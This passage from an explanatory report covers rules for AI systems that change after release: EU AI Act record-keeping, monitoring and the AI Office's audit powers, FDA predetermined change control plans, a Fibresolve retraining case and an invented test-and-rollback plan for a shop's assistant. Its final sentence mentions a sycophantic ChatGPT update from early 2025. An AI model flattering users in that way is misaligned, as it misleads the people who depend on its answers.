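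BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished compliance document, cites Article 26(6) as requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to keep these records for at least six months. A system with a new checkpoint every five hours would go through about 876 versions in that time. Six months may be too short for a rejected applicant who learns of a possible fault a year later.

Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release and to have a written plan for doing so. The European Commission's *Recital 155* says monitoring helps providers deal more quickly with risks from systems that continue to learn. The Omnibus dropped a proposed compulsory template for the plan, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

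The Omnibus also strengthens official audits of some assistants that aren't high-risk. The EU's AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which appear to include ChatGPT and Claude. It can order a company to give it access to a system, explain how the system works and keep relevant data and documents. The office uses these powers to enforce duties the Act already places on the system, so they don't extend Article 15's rule on feedback loops to ordinary chatbots.

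### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes to a device in advance, which is an option between approving every update and letting a system change freely. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one.

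The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued in August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain:

1. a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
2. the methods for developing, testing and releasing them;
3. an assessment of their effects.

The manufacturer must also set the pass marks beforehand. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (2026), a white paper on surgical technology, says that the methods must include acceptance criteria for each change. The manufacturer therefore can't train a new version, look at its results and then choose a standard that it meets.

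*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026) describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its makers retrained it and tested it on patients whose data they hadn't used for training. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it clears). They also had to check that it wasn't meaningfully worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. Keeping the original targets protects against a series of small declines, as the fixed baseline did in the shop's example.

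Fibresolve doesn't learn from patients as doctors use it. It is a "locked" device, which gives the same output for the same input until the manufacturer releases an update. *Adaptability of AI for safety evaluation in regulatory science* (2022) reported that the AI software the FDA had authorised up to then was also typically locked. That evidence is old, and one recent device can't show that all the others are locked. China explicitly forbids medical devices to learn while in use.

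A company could write a similar plan for an assistant. The electronics shop's plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Software may add or remove rewrites of customers' product searches once a day |
| Changes that still need approval | Anything that affects refunds, cancellations or the system prompt |
| Test | 2,000 questions with answers that staff have checked |
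| Limit | No more than 2 points below the last version a person approved |
| If a version fails | Software restores the approved version and alerts an engineer |

Having someone examine the results for two hours a week would add 104 hours of work a year. The reviewer could read a random sample of conversations and look for faults that the test doesn't cover.

Two of the FDA procedure's strengths would be hard to reproduce. The agency is independent of the manufacturer, but the shop would be approving its own plan. Doctors can also eventually establish whether a patient has pulmonary fibrosis, but many of an assistant's answers have no agreed result to test against. Even with strict limits on maths and coding errors, a change plan for ChatGPT in early 2025 could have allowed the flattering update if it set no limit on sycophancy.
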